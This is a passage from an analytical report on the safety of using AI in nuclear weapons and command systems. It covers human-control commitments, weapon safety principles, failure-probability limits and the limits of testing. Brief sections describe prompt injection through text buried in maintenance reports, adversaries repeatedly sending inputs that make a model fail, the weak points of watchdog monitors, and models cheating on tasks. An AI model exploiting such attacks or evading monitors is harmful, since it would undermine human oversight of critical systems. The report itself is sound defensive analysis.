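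Shanahan would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure takes little effort and is worth doing, but a president with ten minutes left couldn't tell from a label how much to discount the assessment. Shanahan concedes that a real crisis may leave no time to ask. Disclosure would probably be most useful in peacetime, when planners can still trace a model's influence and remove it.

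Thirty specialists at a February 2025 workshop nearly reversed the manual's priorities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), they saw little risk in AI for maintenance and more in planning, targeting and decision support. By planning they meant drawing up the war plans leaders choose from, which is broader than planning one aircraft's mission. Still, the manual exempts mission planning because a person acts on the output, and that reason would apply to war plans too. The manual addresses software that could set off a weapon without a person, and the workshop participants were also concerned about software that could mislead the person.

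AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) places the danger almost entirely with people. It argues that no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life, or follow its advice against their own judgment. It predicts that AI will raise the risk of war through arms racing, misperception and speed. The claim about delegation is plausible, but the claim about judgment is open to Lin's objection that a leader may know only what the AI has supplied.

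AI already has this influence at U.S. Strategic Command. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the command's commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help interpret vast streams of data.

### Informing and executing

Some political commitments to human control cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons and its execution. Others also cover the actions that inform the decision, including warning and planning.

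Britain, France and the United States took the broader position in a 2022 United Nations working paper. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. As Shanahan points out, the paper doesn't mention AI. A draft of the State Department's later declaration on military AI contained nearly the same sentence, but the final version doesn't refer to nuclear weapons. The November 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it isn't binding.

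Russia is now the only one of the five major nuclear powers without a comparable commitment. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find that governments have not specified which actions must stay under human oversight. Some may mean that a person has to approve each action (a human "in the loop"), and others that a person supervises and can step in ("on the loop"). In China, "NC3" refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American term includes planning and decision-making, so the two governments could make the same promise about NC3 but commit to different things.

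Congress has so far written the narrower version into law. In July 2024, Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues proposed a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, according to the Congressional Record (2024). Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal year 2025 uses neither phrase. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, says AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and mentions three: the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human actions.

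Section 1638 draws nearly the same line as the manual. Both protect the validation of signals and the human act, and both are less strict about what happens upstream. The section is favorable to the use of AI in early warning, strategic communications and planning. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, reads it the same way. But section 1638 sets no test for a component and names no one to apply it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for judging AI in NC3. An engineer can use the manual to decide where a relay belongs, but has no comparable guidance for a warning classifier.

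Later legislation hasn't filled the gap. The legal think tank LawAI lists five notable AI provisions in the 2026 act, including a steering committee on future AI and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, but none concerns nuclear launch. For 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved an outright ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". That would be much firmer than section 1638, but the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House passed its own defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing that bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the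 House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would restore the word "informing". It would prohibit AI from removing a human from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions, "including initiating or terminating nuclear weapons employment". The manual lets an automated system send a safing command without waiting for anyone, but the word "terminating", read literally, might require a person to approve that command whenever a learned component had detected the fault.

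## Isolating the weapon with strong links, weak links and exclusion regions

A critical signal analysis traces deliberate signals. In a burning aircraft, stray power can also reach a weapon's wires, and American warheads have a separate set of safeguards against that.

The earliest nuclear bombs had little need for strong links, weak links or exclusion regions, because crews kept a capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it shortly before use, sometimes in flight. A crash before then could not cause a nuclear explosion. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that this procedure was too slow for a military that feared a surprise attack. From 1957, the United States built sealed weapons, with the nuclear material permanently inside the high explosive. These weapons were ready at once and needed less maintenance,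 but they always contained everything required for a nuclear explosion.

### What the accidents showed

On January 24, 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina. As the aircraft broke up, two nuclear bombs fell out somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 feet, but neither exploded. One fell freely and broke apart when it hit the ground. The other's parachute opened, and it landed with little damage.

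The parachute is worrying because it also opens in a real attack. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) concludes that an accident may mimic the flight a weapon is built for. A sensor that detects a fall through the air can't distinguish a bomb dropped by its crew from one that fell when the aircraft broke up.

Accounts differ on how close the bomb came to exploding. The official summary says only that no explosion occurred. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote in a 1969 memo, made public in 2013, that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. His alarm looks justified even though the switch worked. Donnell counts 25 "ready/safe" switches, an early safety device of the same general type, that operated when they shouldn't have between 1961 and 1981, through malfunction or human error.

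Later accidents exposed weapons to fire and impact. In December 1964, a B-58 carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire, and parts of the weapons burned. In January 1966, a B-52 carrying four bombs collided with its refueling tanker above Palomares, Spain. Searchers recovered one bomb on land and another from the sea, but the high explosive in the other two went off on impact and scattered radioactive material. Two years later, a B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and fire destroyed all four of its weapons, again causing widespread contamination.

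None of the 32 American accidents between 1950 and 1980 caused even a partial nuclear explosion. At Palomares and Thule, the protection against a nuclear yield worked, but radioactive material still spread. The Pentagon ended airborne alert and set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation.

The accidents also discredited the way engineers had been calculating safety. Many safety switches ran on motors powered by the aircraft's 28-volt supply, and engineers assumed that an accident would disable the wiring harmlessly, either by melting the solder and breaking the circuit or by causing a short circuit that turned the weapon into a dud. They built elaborate probability models on these assumptions. But tests showed that charred insulation and damaged circuit boards behave unpredictably, and that a fire can easily put 28 volts across a safety switch. Plummer and Greenwood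 criticize the engineers for expecting the accident to "manufacture" a safety device out of burnt insulation and melted solder.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia stopped trying to predict how the whole weapon would behave in an accident. Instead, it used three principles to make one small part of the weapon predictable.

Isolation keeps energy away from the parts that could cause a nuclear explosion. A barrier encloses the firing system and detonators in a sealed volume called the exclusion region. A barrier with no openings would make the weapon useless, so it has gates called strong links. Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* compares the firing system of the W76-1, a submarine missile warhead, to a vault with two strong links as shutters, one electrical and one magnetic. When both open, energy from a battery can reach a capacitor, which stores the energy and then releases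 it into the detonators.

Incompatibility means that the gates respond only to something an accident is very unlikely to produce. Designers apply this to energy by making the firing system need a form of power that the aircraft's ordinary wiring doesn't supply. They apply it to information by using a coded pattern, called the unique signal, to open a strong link. A modern weapon typically has two strong links with different patterns. One pattern conveys human intent, and sensors trigger the other when they detect the right flight path.

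Every barrier eventually melts or breaks, so some part that the explosion depends on must fail permanently before the barrier does. This principle is called inoperability, and the part is called a weak link. The capacitor often serves as one.

Donnell combines the three in a definition of "assured safety", which requires the barrier to keep out dangerous energy until the weapon can no longer work. Designers need to know only the order in which a few parts will fail, not which accident will happen.

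### A fire reaches the warhead

In an example from Donnell, the capacitor fails at 300°F and the strong link at 1,100°F. If burning jet fuel surrounds the warhead, both parts work at first. The cables outside begin to char, and stray power may reach the strong link, but the strong link blocks it because the power doesn't carry the unique signal. At 300°F, material inside the capacitor melts, and the weapon can no longer store the energy that fires its detonators, even after it cools. If the strong link then fails at 1,100°F, stray power can enter the exclusion region, but the capacitor that would have stored it has already failed.

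If the temperatures were reversed, the gate would fail while the capacitor still worked. Stray power could then charge the capacitor, so the weak link has to fail first.

A wide gap between the two temperatures doesn't guarantee that the weak link will fail first. A jet of flame could heat the strong link to 1,100°F while a capacitor on the far side of the warhead was still below 300°F. Designers therefore try to put the two parts side by side. Plummer and Greenwood concede that this wasn't always done with the first generation of strong links, and that a hot spot could have defeated the strong link first.

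The barrier had another gap where the detonator cables passed through it, because an accident that exposed those cables could bypass the strong links. Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, put a strong link at the detonator. A small explosive pellet has to rotate into line before the detonator can set off the main charge. The pellet is also the heat-sensitive weak link, so the strong link and the part that must fail first are in the same place.

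Weak links only help in the conditions they are built for. A crash without a fire doesn't melt anything, so the barrier and strong links must survive the crushing, or some other essential part must break first. Donnell notes that the most severe conditions aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A large fire may disable the capacitor quickly, while a lesser accident could damage the barrier and leave the capacitor working.

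### How long the unique signal must be

The standard unique signal has 24 events, each of type A or B, such as a short or long electrical pulse. Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the process to a maze with a choice at every step. A correct event moves the strong link's mechanism forward one position. A wrong event locks it, and in most designs no later signal can unlock it. The mechanism typically holds the correct pattern as a set of steel teeth. The patterns are usually unclassified because they guard against accidents, whereas PALs guard against unauthorized use.

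If each of the 24 events were a fair coin toss, the chance of producing the pattern by accident would be (1/2)²⁴, or one in 16,777,216. Cooper (2002) explains in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* that designers can't claim odds that good, because a circuit damaged in an accident may strongly favor one kind of pulse.

Spray and Cooper use the example of a pattern of 23 As followed by one B. Coin tosses would produce it once in about 17 million attempts, like any other pattern of that length. A faulty circuit that produces an A 23 times out of 24 would produce it with a probability of (23/24)²³ × 1/24, or about one in 64.

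Designers guard against this by using 12 As and 12 Bs. Any bias toward A or B then makes the correct pattern less likely, so if the events are independent, the worst case is that A and B are equally likely, as in fair coin tosses. But an alternating pattern (ABABAB...) also has 12 of each, and a loose wire swinging between two contacts might produce it almost every time. The pattern therefore also needs nearly equal numbers of the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB.

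Suppose that a pattern contains those pairs 6, 6, 5 and 6 times, and that each event in an accident depends only on the one before it. By Spray and Cooper's formula, which ignores the first event, the worst possible accident produces the pattern with a probability of:

(6/12)⁶ × (6/12)⁶ × (5/11)⁵ × (6/11)⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

That is about one in 8 million. More complicated accidents could be more likely to produce the signal, so designers also avoid symmetry, long repeated strings and runs of more than four identical events.

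Each strong link, with its barrier and weak link, is supposed to fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000, and Spray and Cooper wanted the signal to add almost nothing to that risk. They allowed for unrecognized weaknesses that might make the pattern 100 to 1,000 times easier to produce. A 1,000-fold increase would raise odds of one in 8 million to one in 8,000, which is still well below the one-in-1,000 limit. They acknowledged that the choice of 24 events rests partly on engineering judgment.

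A strong link that can reset itself needs a longer signal, because a fault can send another signal after each wrong one. Spray and Cooper allowed for an electrical fault lasting 30 days. If the fault sent one signal every 10 seconds, a rate invented for illustration, it would send 259,200 in that time and have about a one-in-31 chance of producing the one-in-8-million pattern.

An early resettable strong link, the MC2969, used a signal of 47 events. Coin tosses would match it about once in 140 trillion attempts. But because the pattern is badly balanced, Cooper calculates a worst-case match probability of 7.8 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in 128 million, which is about a million times higher.

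### Why software may not know the pattern

These odds apply only if an accident has to produce the events one at a time. If a computer between the crew and the weapon already stores the whole pattern, one misdirected instruction could make the computer send it. An accident would then need only one coincidence instead of 24 separate ones.

Spray and Cooper therefore want no part of the pattern stored anywhere along the route. A crew member brings the pattern on a separate object, such as a memory key, and plugs it in only when the weapon is about to be used. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (1994) likewise required the information to be physically unavailable to the signal generator until needed. Equipment along the route must pass on each event separately, treat all events alike, and not count them.

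Spray and Cooper suggest looking for hidden copies of the pattern by asking which components would have to change if the pattern changed. Any such component holds some of the pattern.

The same reasoning limits error correction. Software may decide whether a garbled event looks more like an A or a B, as long as it applies the same rule every time. It must not use the event's position in the sequence or what should come next. Wrong events lock the strong link, so software that corrects them toward the expected pattern removes the protection.

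Some aircraft equipment broke these rules for convenience. The crew typed eight characters on a keyboard, and software expanded them into the 47 events for the MC2969. Spray and Cooper's formula gives a worst case of one in four for those eight keystrokes. The expansion also kept most wrong sequences from reaching the strong link, where they would have locked it.

### Physics before behavior

*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) ranks inherent safety highest. Early bombs had it whenever their capsules were kept outside the bomb. Next comes passive safety, such as a wall, which protects without having to act. An active feature, like a car's air bag, must act at the right moment, so it can fail by not acting. Brewer accepts active features if their physics is sound in the conditions they will meet.

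Donnell points out that no number of destructive tests could cover every possible accident. Engineers can instead identify the property that safety depends on, test samples of the material and control how the factory makes it. For example, a capacitor that melts at 300°F will melt in any accident that heats it to that temperature, even one nobody foresaw. Similarly, strong links are mechanical because engineers can predict how metal parts will respond to heat and force.

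The old belief about melting solder also relied on physics, but nobody had designed the solder to fail that way or shown that it would. Physical failure is a good safeguard when engineers design it and verify that it happens.

Spray and Cooper also reject relying on electronics to detect and block an accidental unique signal, because the accident that produced the signal could also disable them. The same objection would apply to an AI model that monitors arming signals and stops suspicious ones. Such a model might still be worth adding, but the case for the weapon's safety shouldn't depend on it.

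### Isolating a learned component

Isolation carries over to AI fairly well. The Department of the Air Force suggests giving a model a separate processor and memory. Engineers can also give it its own power supply and a single link that can physically carry data only out of the model.

Deciding how narrow that link has to be is difficult. Donnell observes that every barrier leaks a little energy, so designers need to know how much would be dangerous. Information also leaks in small amounts. If a model may send only one of four status codes at a time, each code carries two bits, so 12 messages are enough to spell out a 24-event pattern. The narrow link slows the leak but doesn't stop it, so protection also requires limiting what the receiver can do, for example by connecting it only to four lamps.

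Engineers would then have to look for routes that pass through the barrier for a legitimate reason, as the detonator cables do. Maintenance ports and software updates are obvious examples. The operator is another, because advice on a screen bypasses all the hardware if someone acts on it.

### Inputs that a model can't refuse

Incompatibility works because a strong link responds to only two kinds of event, and anything else either locks it or has no effect. Foundation models, by contrast, are useful because they accept almost any text or image. A sentence buried in a maintenance report can therefore act as an instruction to the model reading it, an attack known as prompt injection. Filters can remove some of these sentences, but to catch them all, a filter would have to recognize an instruction in any wording or language.

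Engineers could restrict the model's input to numbers in fixed fields. This would remove most hidden instructions, but also much of the reason for using a foundation model. Even a simple classifier usually assigns every input to a category. One that sorts radar tracks into missiles and other objects will put pure static into one of those groups unless its designers add a way to reject such input.

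Even before it is connected to anything, a language model may also contain the pattern, which would violate the rule against storing it. Cooper's unclassified report includes the patterns for two strong links, and a model trained on public documents may have learned them. Spray and Cooper's question about what would have to change has no practical answer for a language model, because engineers can't reliably identify which numbers in the model store a particular fact. This is a strong reason to keep language models off any channel where they could send events that a strong link would accept.

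### A model has no melting point

Inoperability is the hardest principle to apply to AI. Enough heat will destroy the chip that runs a model, just as it destroys a capacitor. The principle is more difficult to apply when the chip survives but the model has bad inputs or damaged memory.

A weak link needs a known point past which it can't work at all, even though engineers usually welcome tolerance of damage. An ordinary program with a damaged instruction often crashes, but a neural network usually keeps running when a fault changes some of its numbers, because its calculations are spread over so many of them. Its answers may get slightly or much worse while looking the same as before. Sometimes the output is obvious gibberish, which a simple check can catch, but often it is a plausible sentence or a confident score.

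Bad inputs cause the same problem in an undamaged model. If half of a radar's antenna fails, a classifier may keep scoring tracks from the remaining data with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Substitutes and their limits

A hardware watchdog applies the keep-alive idea to the model, cutting it off when its regular signals stop. This catches a crash, but a model that malfunctions without crashing can keep sending the signals. A better watchdog would give the model test cases with known answers.

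Suppose the watchdog gives the model one test a minute, drawn from cases that the undamaged model gets right, and cuts the power after a wrong answer. If damage makes the model wrong on 5% of such cases, the watchdog will take 20 minutes on average to detect it. The model has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of still running after 10 minutes. If the damage affects only a rare kind of input that isn't among the tests, the watchdog will never detect it.

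Engineers can make the cutoff nearly passive by using a switch that needs power to stay closed, so that a power failure also disconnects the model. They should also require a person to reset the switch, because a model that restarts automatically gets repeated attempts, the same problem that meant the MC2969 needed a longer signal. A model that issues warnings also needs a backup for when the watchdog cuts it off.

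Fixed-format outputs serve the purpose of incompatibility. A small piece of ordinary logic accepts only a few permitted codes from the model, which stops malformed or unexpected messages but not wrong answers in the right format. With four permitted codes, a model that had failed completely and was choosing among them at random would send the most alarming one a quarter of the time.

Making that code 24 events long wouldn't restore the strong link's odds, because either the model or the software that formats its answers would have to store the code, and a single wrong decision would send all of it. The keyboard for the MC2969 had much the same flaw.

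Other devices imitate weak links more directly. A thermal fuse in the model's power supply would reliably shut the model down in a fire, but it wouldn't trip when the model is confused, because confusion doesn't raise the fuse's temperature. A monitor could disconnect the model when its inputs look unlike its training data, but the monitor would be an active safeguard and would have to calculate correctly in the same unfamiliar conditions that confuse the model.

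The memory key is the closest counterpart to the nuclear design. A model could draft a plan on a computer with no connection to the weapon system, and an officer would have to carry the approved version across on the key and load it. The model then can't send anything by itself, however badly it fails. But an officer who believes a wrong draft can still load it.

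## Setting a failure probability and showing it is met

Any of these safeguards can fail, so someone has to decide what chance of failure is acceptable and show that the equipment stays below it. American weapons engineers have set such limits since the 1950s. Showing that a weapon meets them proved much harder, and the argument the engineers eventually found depends on physical properties that a learned component doesn't have.

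### From natural disasters to the Walske criteria

A 1955 Army study used natural disasters to set limits on how often accidental nuclear explosions could be accepted. The country had survived fifty years of floods, tornadoes and earthquakes, so the Army's analysts inferred that it could survive nuclear accidents that did similar damage at a similar rate. According to *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, by Hellman of Stanford University, the limits were one accidental explosion of more than 10 megatons in 100,000 years and one of 1 to 10 kilotons in 125 years. Hellman could make sense of the first figure only by assuming that one explosion would kill about 50 million Americans, roughly a third of the population at the time. The 1957 report reused the Army's figures but said the public would probably not treat a nuclear accident like an earthquake, because people would blame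 the military.

By the mid-1960s, a typical requirement limited the chance of a premature detonation to one in a million, without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year or per accident. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how this was resolved by Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that passed the Pentagon's requirements to the Atomic Energy Commission. If the figure applied to each weapon, an arsenal of about 10,000 weapons would have a one in 100 chance of a detonation, which no official could defend. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million per weapon per accident. Walske kept that figure for accidents and made the limit for everyday conditions 1,000 times stricter, which reduced the risk for the whole arsenal to one in 100,000.

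Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces the letter of March 14, 1968, that set out what engineers now call the Walske criteria. The criteria cap the chance that a weapon will cause an unintended nuclear explosion when nobody has yet prearmed it:

- In normal environments, the cap is one in a billion over the weapon's whole life.
- In abnormal environments, it is one in a million for each accident or exposure.

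Walske's letter also passed on an informal understanding that the new limits would not add to development time or costs. That was far too optimistic, because meeting the limits required strong links and weak links, which Sandia had yet to develop. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* notes that only half the stockpile had the new safety design as late as 1990.

Both limits are still in force. The U.S. Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (August 2026) repeats them for new and refurbished weapons.

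### The Air Force's limits

The Walske criteria cover the bomb or warhead. DAFMAN 91-118, the Air Force's design manual for whole weapon systems, sets limits for the missile or aircraft that carries the bomb or warhead (Department of the Air Force, 2023).

| Unwanted event | Probability below | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| A ground-launched missile carries out a programmed launch | 1 in 10¹² | missile lifetime |
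| A missile's motor ignites | 1 in 10⁷ | missile lifetime |
| The system sends the prearming signals | 1 in 10⁶ | delivery vehicle lifetime |
| Other stray power or messages reach the weapon | 1 in 10⁴ | delivery vehicle lifetime |
| An aircraft drops a weapon while the release system is locked | 1 in 10⁶ | weapon station lifetime |
| An aircraft drops a weapon while the release system is unlocked | 1 in 10³ | unlocking |
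| The arming and fuzing system fails after prearming but before launch or release | 1 in 10⁴ | prearmed weapon |
| The system wrongly confirms the weapon's alignment or navigation | 1 in 10³ | missile |
| Nuclear yield without the proper prearming signal or flight conditions | 1 in 10⁹ | weapon's stockpile lifetime |
| The same, in an accident | 1 in 10⁶ | weapon exposed |
| Nuclear yield after prearming and launch or release, but without the arming signal | 1 in 10⁴ | launch or release |

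The limit for a programmed launch is less strict than it looks, because it covers a missile's whole service life and there are many missiles. In a force of 400, it allows a one-in-2.5-billion chance that any of them ever launches itself. A plausible reason this limit is stricter than the warhead's is that a programmed launch would put the warhead through the real flight its sensors must detect before it can arm.

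The manual sets no probability limit for authorization. Evaluators assessing an aircraft must assume the PAL is already unlocked, so the lock can't count toward meeting the other limits. The limits for critical functions apply only in normal environments. For accidents, the manual calls for protective features in the aircraft or missile but sets no probability for them to meet.

Two further rules don't involve probabilities. No single component failure may trigger a critical function, and neither may any two independent human errors or unauthorized acts. The manual also requires that every piece of certified equipment that interfaces with a critical function be shown to meet the limits, and this would apply to an AI component in that position.

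### Multiplying barriers

Wolfgang explains that a single device with a failure probability of one in a million is "almost impossible to verify", because the tests would use up far more parts than the factory would ever make for the weapons. Designers therefore claim a failure probability of only one in 1,000 for each barrier and multiply the probabilities, as in the example of the three locks. Three barriers give one in a billion, which meets the limit for normal conditions, though nobody has tested a weapon a billion times. In Wolfgang's example of an accident, the damage bypasses one barrier, and the remaining two give one in a million.

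The accident record can't replace this argument. Weaver points out that accidents have been too few and too different from one another to support statistics. Besides using passive parts, engineers build computer models of fires and crashes and check the models with physical tests.

Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose that one in every 100 failures of the first barrier has a cause that also defeats the second. The chance that both fail is then one in 100,000, ten times the limit for accidents, even though each barrier meets its own target. Weaver warns that independence gets harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex.

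An engineer can explain physically why the same event shouldn't defeat both a steel lock and a capacitor that melts, but there is no comparable explanation for two neural networks, especially if their developers trained them on similar data. Even for ordinary software, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need.

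### How long a test would take

Without an argument from physics, the evidence has to come from trials. Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Time at one trial a second |
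|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10³ | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10⁶ | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 10⁹ | 3 billion | 95 years |
| 1 in 10¹² | 3 trillion | 95,000 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials required from 3/p to about 4.7/p, so the 35-day test becomes a 55-day one. By the same formula, the accident record is weak evidence of safety. Even if all 32 American accidents between 1950 and 1980 had been equally dangerous, the fact that none produced a nuclear yield would only rule out a probability of yield above about 9% per accident.

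Software has an advantage over hardware because testers can copy it, so a thousand copies of a model could finish the 95-year test in 35 days. But the testers would need three billion realistic cases, each with a known right answer, and they would have to recognize every failure. They have no real attacks to draw on, so they would have to simulate most of the cases, and the result would depend partly on how accurate the simulator is.

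Software engineers reached much the same conclusion before anyone proposed using language models with nuclear weapons. Butler and Finelli found that the usual statistical methods require impractically large amounts of testing, and that models that extrapolate from a program's improving record don't avoid the problem. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ladkin (2005) advises engineers to stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they can't demonstrate.

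Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the pessimists' arithmetic, because an hour of testing can support a claimed failure probability of one in 1,000, which is all that Wolfgang's designers require of each barrier.

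### From a lifetime to a single use

A benchmark counts errors per answer, but most of the Air Force's limits apply to a whole lifetime, so comparing them requires an estimate of how often people will use the component.

Suppose an aircraft's crew consults a model 100 times a day for 30 years, or about 1.1 million times, and any wrong answer would send the prearming signals. This would be a terrible design, but it makes the calculation simple. If the limit for the aircraft's lifetime is one in a million, the limit per use is about one in 1.1 trillion, and verifying that at one trial a second would take about 104,000 years. If the one-in-a-million limit applied to each answer instead, a model that only just met it would have about a two-in-three chance of sending the signals during the aircraft's lifetime.

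Barriers behind the model make the limit much easier to meet and to test. If a wrong answer also had to get past two independent barriers, each of which stops all but one in 1,000, the model could be wrong about once in 1.1 million uses, and testers could check that rate in 38 days. In practice, the limit would also have to cover failures in the rest of the aircraft's equipment. If the model were allowed only a tenth of the limit, the test would take more than a year.

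A reasonable approach for a program office is to claim only as much reliability for the model as trials can support, and to rely on physical barriers for the rest. The model is in the wrong part of the system if the safety case requires it to be wrong no more than once in a billion times.

### What models scored in 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures how often current models get easy things wrong. Each of 18 models answered 544 questions six times, on tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule about letters. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the results show whether a model that answers one version correctly can also answer the others.

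The best of the 18 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was wrong 2.2% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong 6.6% of the time, and the weakest model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was wrong 31.3% of the time. Scores were lower when a model had to get all four versions of a question right four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 92.4% chance of doing this, and the top five models averaged 85.8%.

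An error rate of 2.2% is about 24 billion times the per-use limit for the imaginary aircraft without barriers. That comparison is mostly unfair, for several reasons:

- Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on their selection panel had failed it. The error rate on ordinary questions would be lower.
- About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. A component that reads numbers from fixed fields would avoid that problem.
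- A wrong answer isn't necessarily a dangerous one. Many were near misses, such as a count that was off by one.
- People make mistakes too. Individual human testers got 9.2% of the original questions wrong, and that was after the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest.

The human error rate is a weaker argument for using the models than it seems, because the Air Force doesn't trust one person with a critical function either. Its rule about two independent human errors assumes that people will make mistakes.

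The fairest comparison is with limits that already apply to a single event, such as the one-in-1,000 limit on dropping a weapon after unlocking, because the units match even though the tasks differ. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on these questions is 22 times that limit. A specialized classifier might do far better on its narrow task, but its developers would need at least 3,000 failure-free trials to show that it met the limit.

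The benchmark is also too small to show that a model meets a stricter limit. Each model gave 3,264 answers to 544 questions. A perfect score would support a claimed failure probability of about one in 1,100 if every answer were an independent trial, but only one in 180 if each question counted once. These error rates also don't cover deliberate misbehavior, such as cheating on a task, which testers measure separately.

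### When trials stop counting

The 3/p rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the inputs the component will receive in service. A small change in wording can be enough to make a model fail. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four variants, it usually failed only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried only those three would have seen 18 correct answers and no failures. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, so a second model may not catch the first one's mistakes.

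Crises cause a larger change. Suppose that one input in 100,000 looks like the start of a war, and that a model gets a tenth of those wrong and everything else right. On average, the model meets a limit of one error per million inputs, because almost all of its inputs come from quiet days. But during a crisis, most of its inputs may look like the start of a war, and it will get about a tenth of those wrong.

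An adversary doesn't choose inputs at random. If a model fails on one input in a billion, an adversary who finds that input can send it repeatedly and make the failure rate as high as they like. Nuclear engineers have never had a good number for the risk of deliberate misuse. Around 1970, a task group that Stevens set up at Sandia tried to find a level of accident risk the public would accept, but it had so much trouble with deliberate unauthorized acts that it stopped work. The Department of Energy still handles such acts separately, requiring measures against them but publishing no probability. Some of the requirements are classified.

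Finally, trial results apply only to the version tested. A capacitor made to the same specification behaves like the last one, but a retrained model may not, so its count of failure-free trials has to restart from zero. Customers of a commercial service may not control when the model changes. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their evaluation, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models that had helped select the questions, and redirected requests for it to a newer model. A nuclear program would at least need its own frozen copy of any model it used.

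### A ceiling on accidental launch

The Air Force's limits don't cover a strike that a leader orders because of a false warning. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that nuclear-armed states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch that would include such strikes, and suggest one in 10 million per year. Each state could configure its command system however it liked, with or without AI, as long as the whole system stayed below that maximum.

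Saltini and Pan take the regulation of civil nuclear power as their model. American regulators once only prescribed safety features. Beginning with a 1975 study, they learned to estimate the probability of whole sequences of failures, and by 1986 their benchmark was that a reactor accident should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. Saltini and Pan argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop resembles the older rules, because it prescribes a feature without showing how much risk remains.

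They would estimate that risk with an event tree, which starts with a fault and multiplies the chances that each safeguard misses it. In their example, an AI system produces false data about a threat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this happens once a year. Automatic cross-checks miss it one time in 100, operators miss what remains one time in 100, and leaders act on what reaches them one time in 1,000. The risk is then one in 10 million per year, which is equal to the ceiling. If pressure makes the operators miss one in ten, the risk rises to one in a million per year, ten times the ceiling.

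The method treats human control as a safeguard that can fail, which is better than treating it as a guarantee. But the last two numbers are guesses about how frightened people would act, and the result is only as reliable as those guesses. The method also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, although the operators and the leaders may all be looking at the same false data.

The ceiling would depend mainly on guesses about false warnings and bad decisions. If a force of 400 missiles just met the Air Force's limit for programmed launches over 30 years, the chance of a fault launching one of them would be about one in 75 billion per year. Saltini and Pan's ceiling is 7,500 times higher. Nearly all of the permitted risk would therefore come from these two sources, for which the evidence is weakest.

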